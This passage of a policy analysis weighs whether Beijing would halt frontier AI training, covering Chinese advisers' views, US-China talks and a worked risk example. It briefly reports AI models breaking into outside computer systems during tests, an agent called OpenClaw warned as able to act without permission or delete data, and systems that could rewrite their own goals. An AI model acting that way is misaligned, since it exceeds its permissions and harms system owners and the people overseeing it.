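MOFCOM and Guo were responding to a proposal that would have slowed China by cutting off its chips, so their answers offer little evidence of how Beijing would respond to an equal pause on both sides. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert, who thought each company wanted its rivals to slow down but none would do so itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson expressed a similar fear, saying the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its lead over China.

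Chinese advisers returned to the subject at a Hong Kong forum reported in early December. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a member of a national advisory committee on AI, as saying that development was "paramount". Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace. The speakers were scientists and policy advisers, despite the headline's reference to "leaders", so their remarks are not a government decision.

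Gao did name an exception, arguing that restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This would be a narrow trigger for a halt, and engineers would find it hard to measure. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, warned at the same forum that developers may not know beforehand when a model will cross its limits. If Xue is right, a rule that applies only after a model has rewritten its goals could take effect too late.

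### The dialogue with the United States

Beijing could have less to lose from a halt if it had an agreement with Washington. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the two countries had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. None of these agreements obliges either country to stop a training run.

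Progress since the summit is uncertain. Phoenix reported that the next talks were due in November, but according to Kanchwala, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on the subject at that month's APEC summit in Shenzhen. Gong Ke wants the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report. Until they do, Chinese officials may not recognise an American warning as grounds for stopping a similar model in China.

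A calculation with invented figures shows why a joint arrangement matters. Suppose Chinese developers have a 1% chance of causing a global AI disaster in the coming year and foreign developers have a 3% chance. If China alone halted training and this eliminated the risk from its own developers, the total would fall from about 4% to 3%. China would bear the full economic cost and still face most of the danger. If everyone stopped, nearly all the risk would disappear, provided each government could check that the others had complied. A leader who took the danger seriously but expected other countries to carry on might reasonably refuse a general pause.

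### Competition against fear of losing control

Competition is a strong reason to expect Beijing to avoid a general halt. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A pause could widen it considerably. American chip restrictions are another reason, because officials who fear falling behind will be reluctant to leave scarce chips idle. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both the US government and American AI companies acting against methods that Chinese developers have relied on.

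But this argument is much weaker when applied to a single developer. The Hangzhou run uses only a tiny share of China's computing power, and other companies could continue while officials examined it. Stopping Alibaba or DeepSeek would do more harm, but several capable competitors would remain.

Fear of instability could also change the leadership's priorities quickly. An Asia Society analysis that Zhang and colleagues cite concluded that the Chinese government's main concern about AI was control of information. A model that organised protests or spread damaging leaks might therefore provoke a faster response than one with a worrying score on a biology test. Job losses could also cause unrest. Wang said in November that the government would monitor AI's effect on employment and support workers who suffered from it.

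Officials have already reacted to an AI agent that might escape its user's control. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. An industry ministry database carried a warning in February that bad instructions, configuration errors or a malicious takeover could lead it to act without permission. In March, CNCERT warned that the agent might delete emails and important production data after misunderstanding a user. That month, Reuters reported that the authorities had warned state-owned companies and government agencies against using it. Officials acted before a catastrophe, but they restricted where people could use the software and did not try to stop its development.

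An accident abroad seems unlikely to trigger a halt on its own. Phoenix linked Beijing's new urgency about legislation to incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside computer systems during tests. The NDRC responded to the wider debate with plans for a law that would include transition periods, and it announced no pause for Chinese models with similar abilities.

If a serious accident occurred in China and officials could trace it to one developer, they would probably order a halt within hours or days. They would have victims to protect and a specific training run to stop, and the developer's rivals could continue developing models. A precautionary halt across the whole industry seems unlikely unless the United States accepted similar limits or the leadership believed that every advanced model posed the same danger.

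The hardest case is an alarming result that only the developer knows about, such as the Hangzhou model's knowledge of viruses. No threshold obliges the company's ethics committee to stop the run or tell the CAC. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke called for mandatory incident reporting, but under such a rule officials would learn of this kind of result only if dangerous test results counted as incidents.
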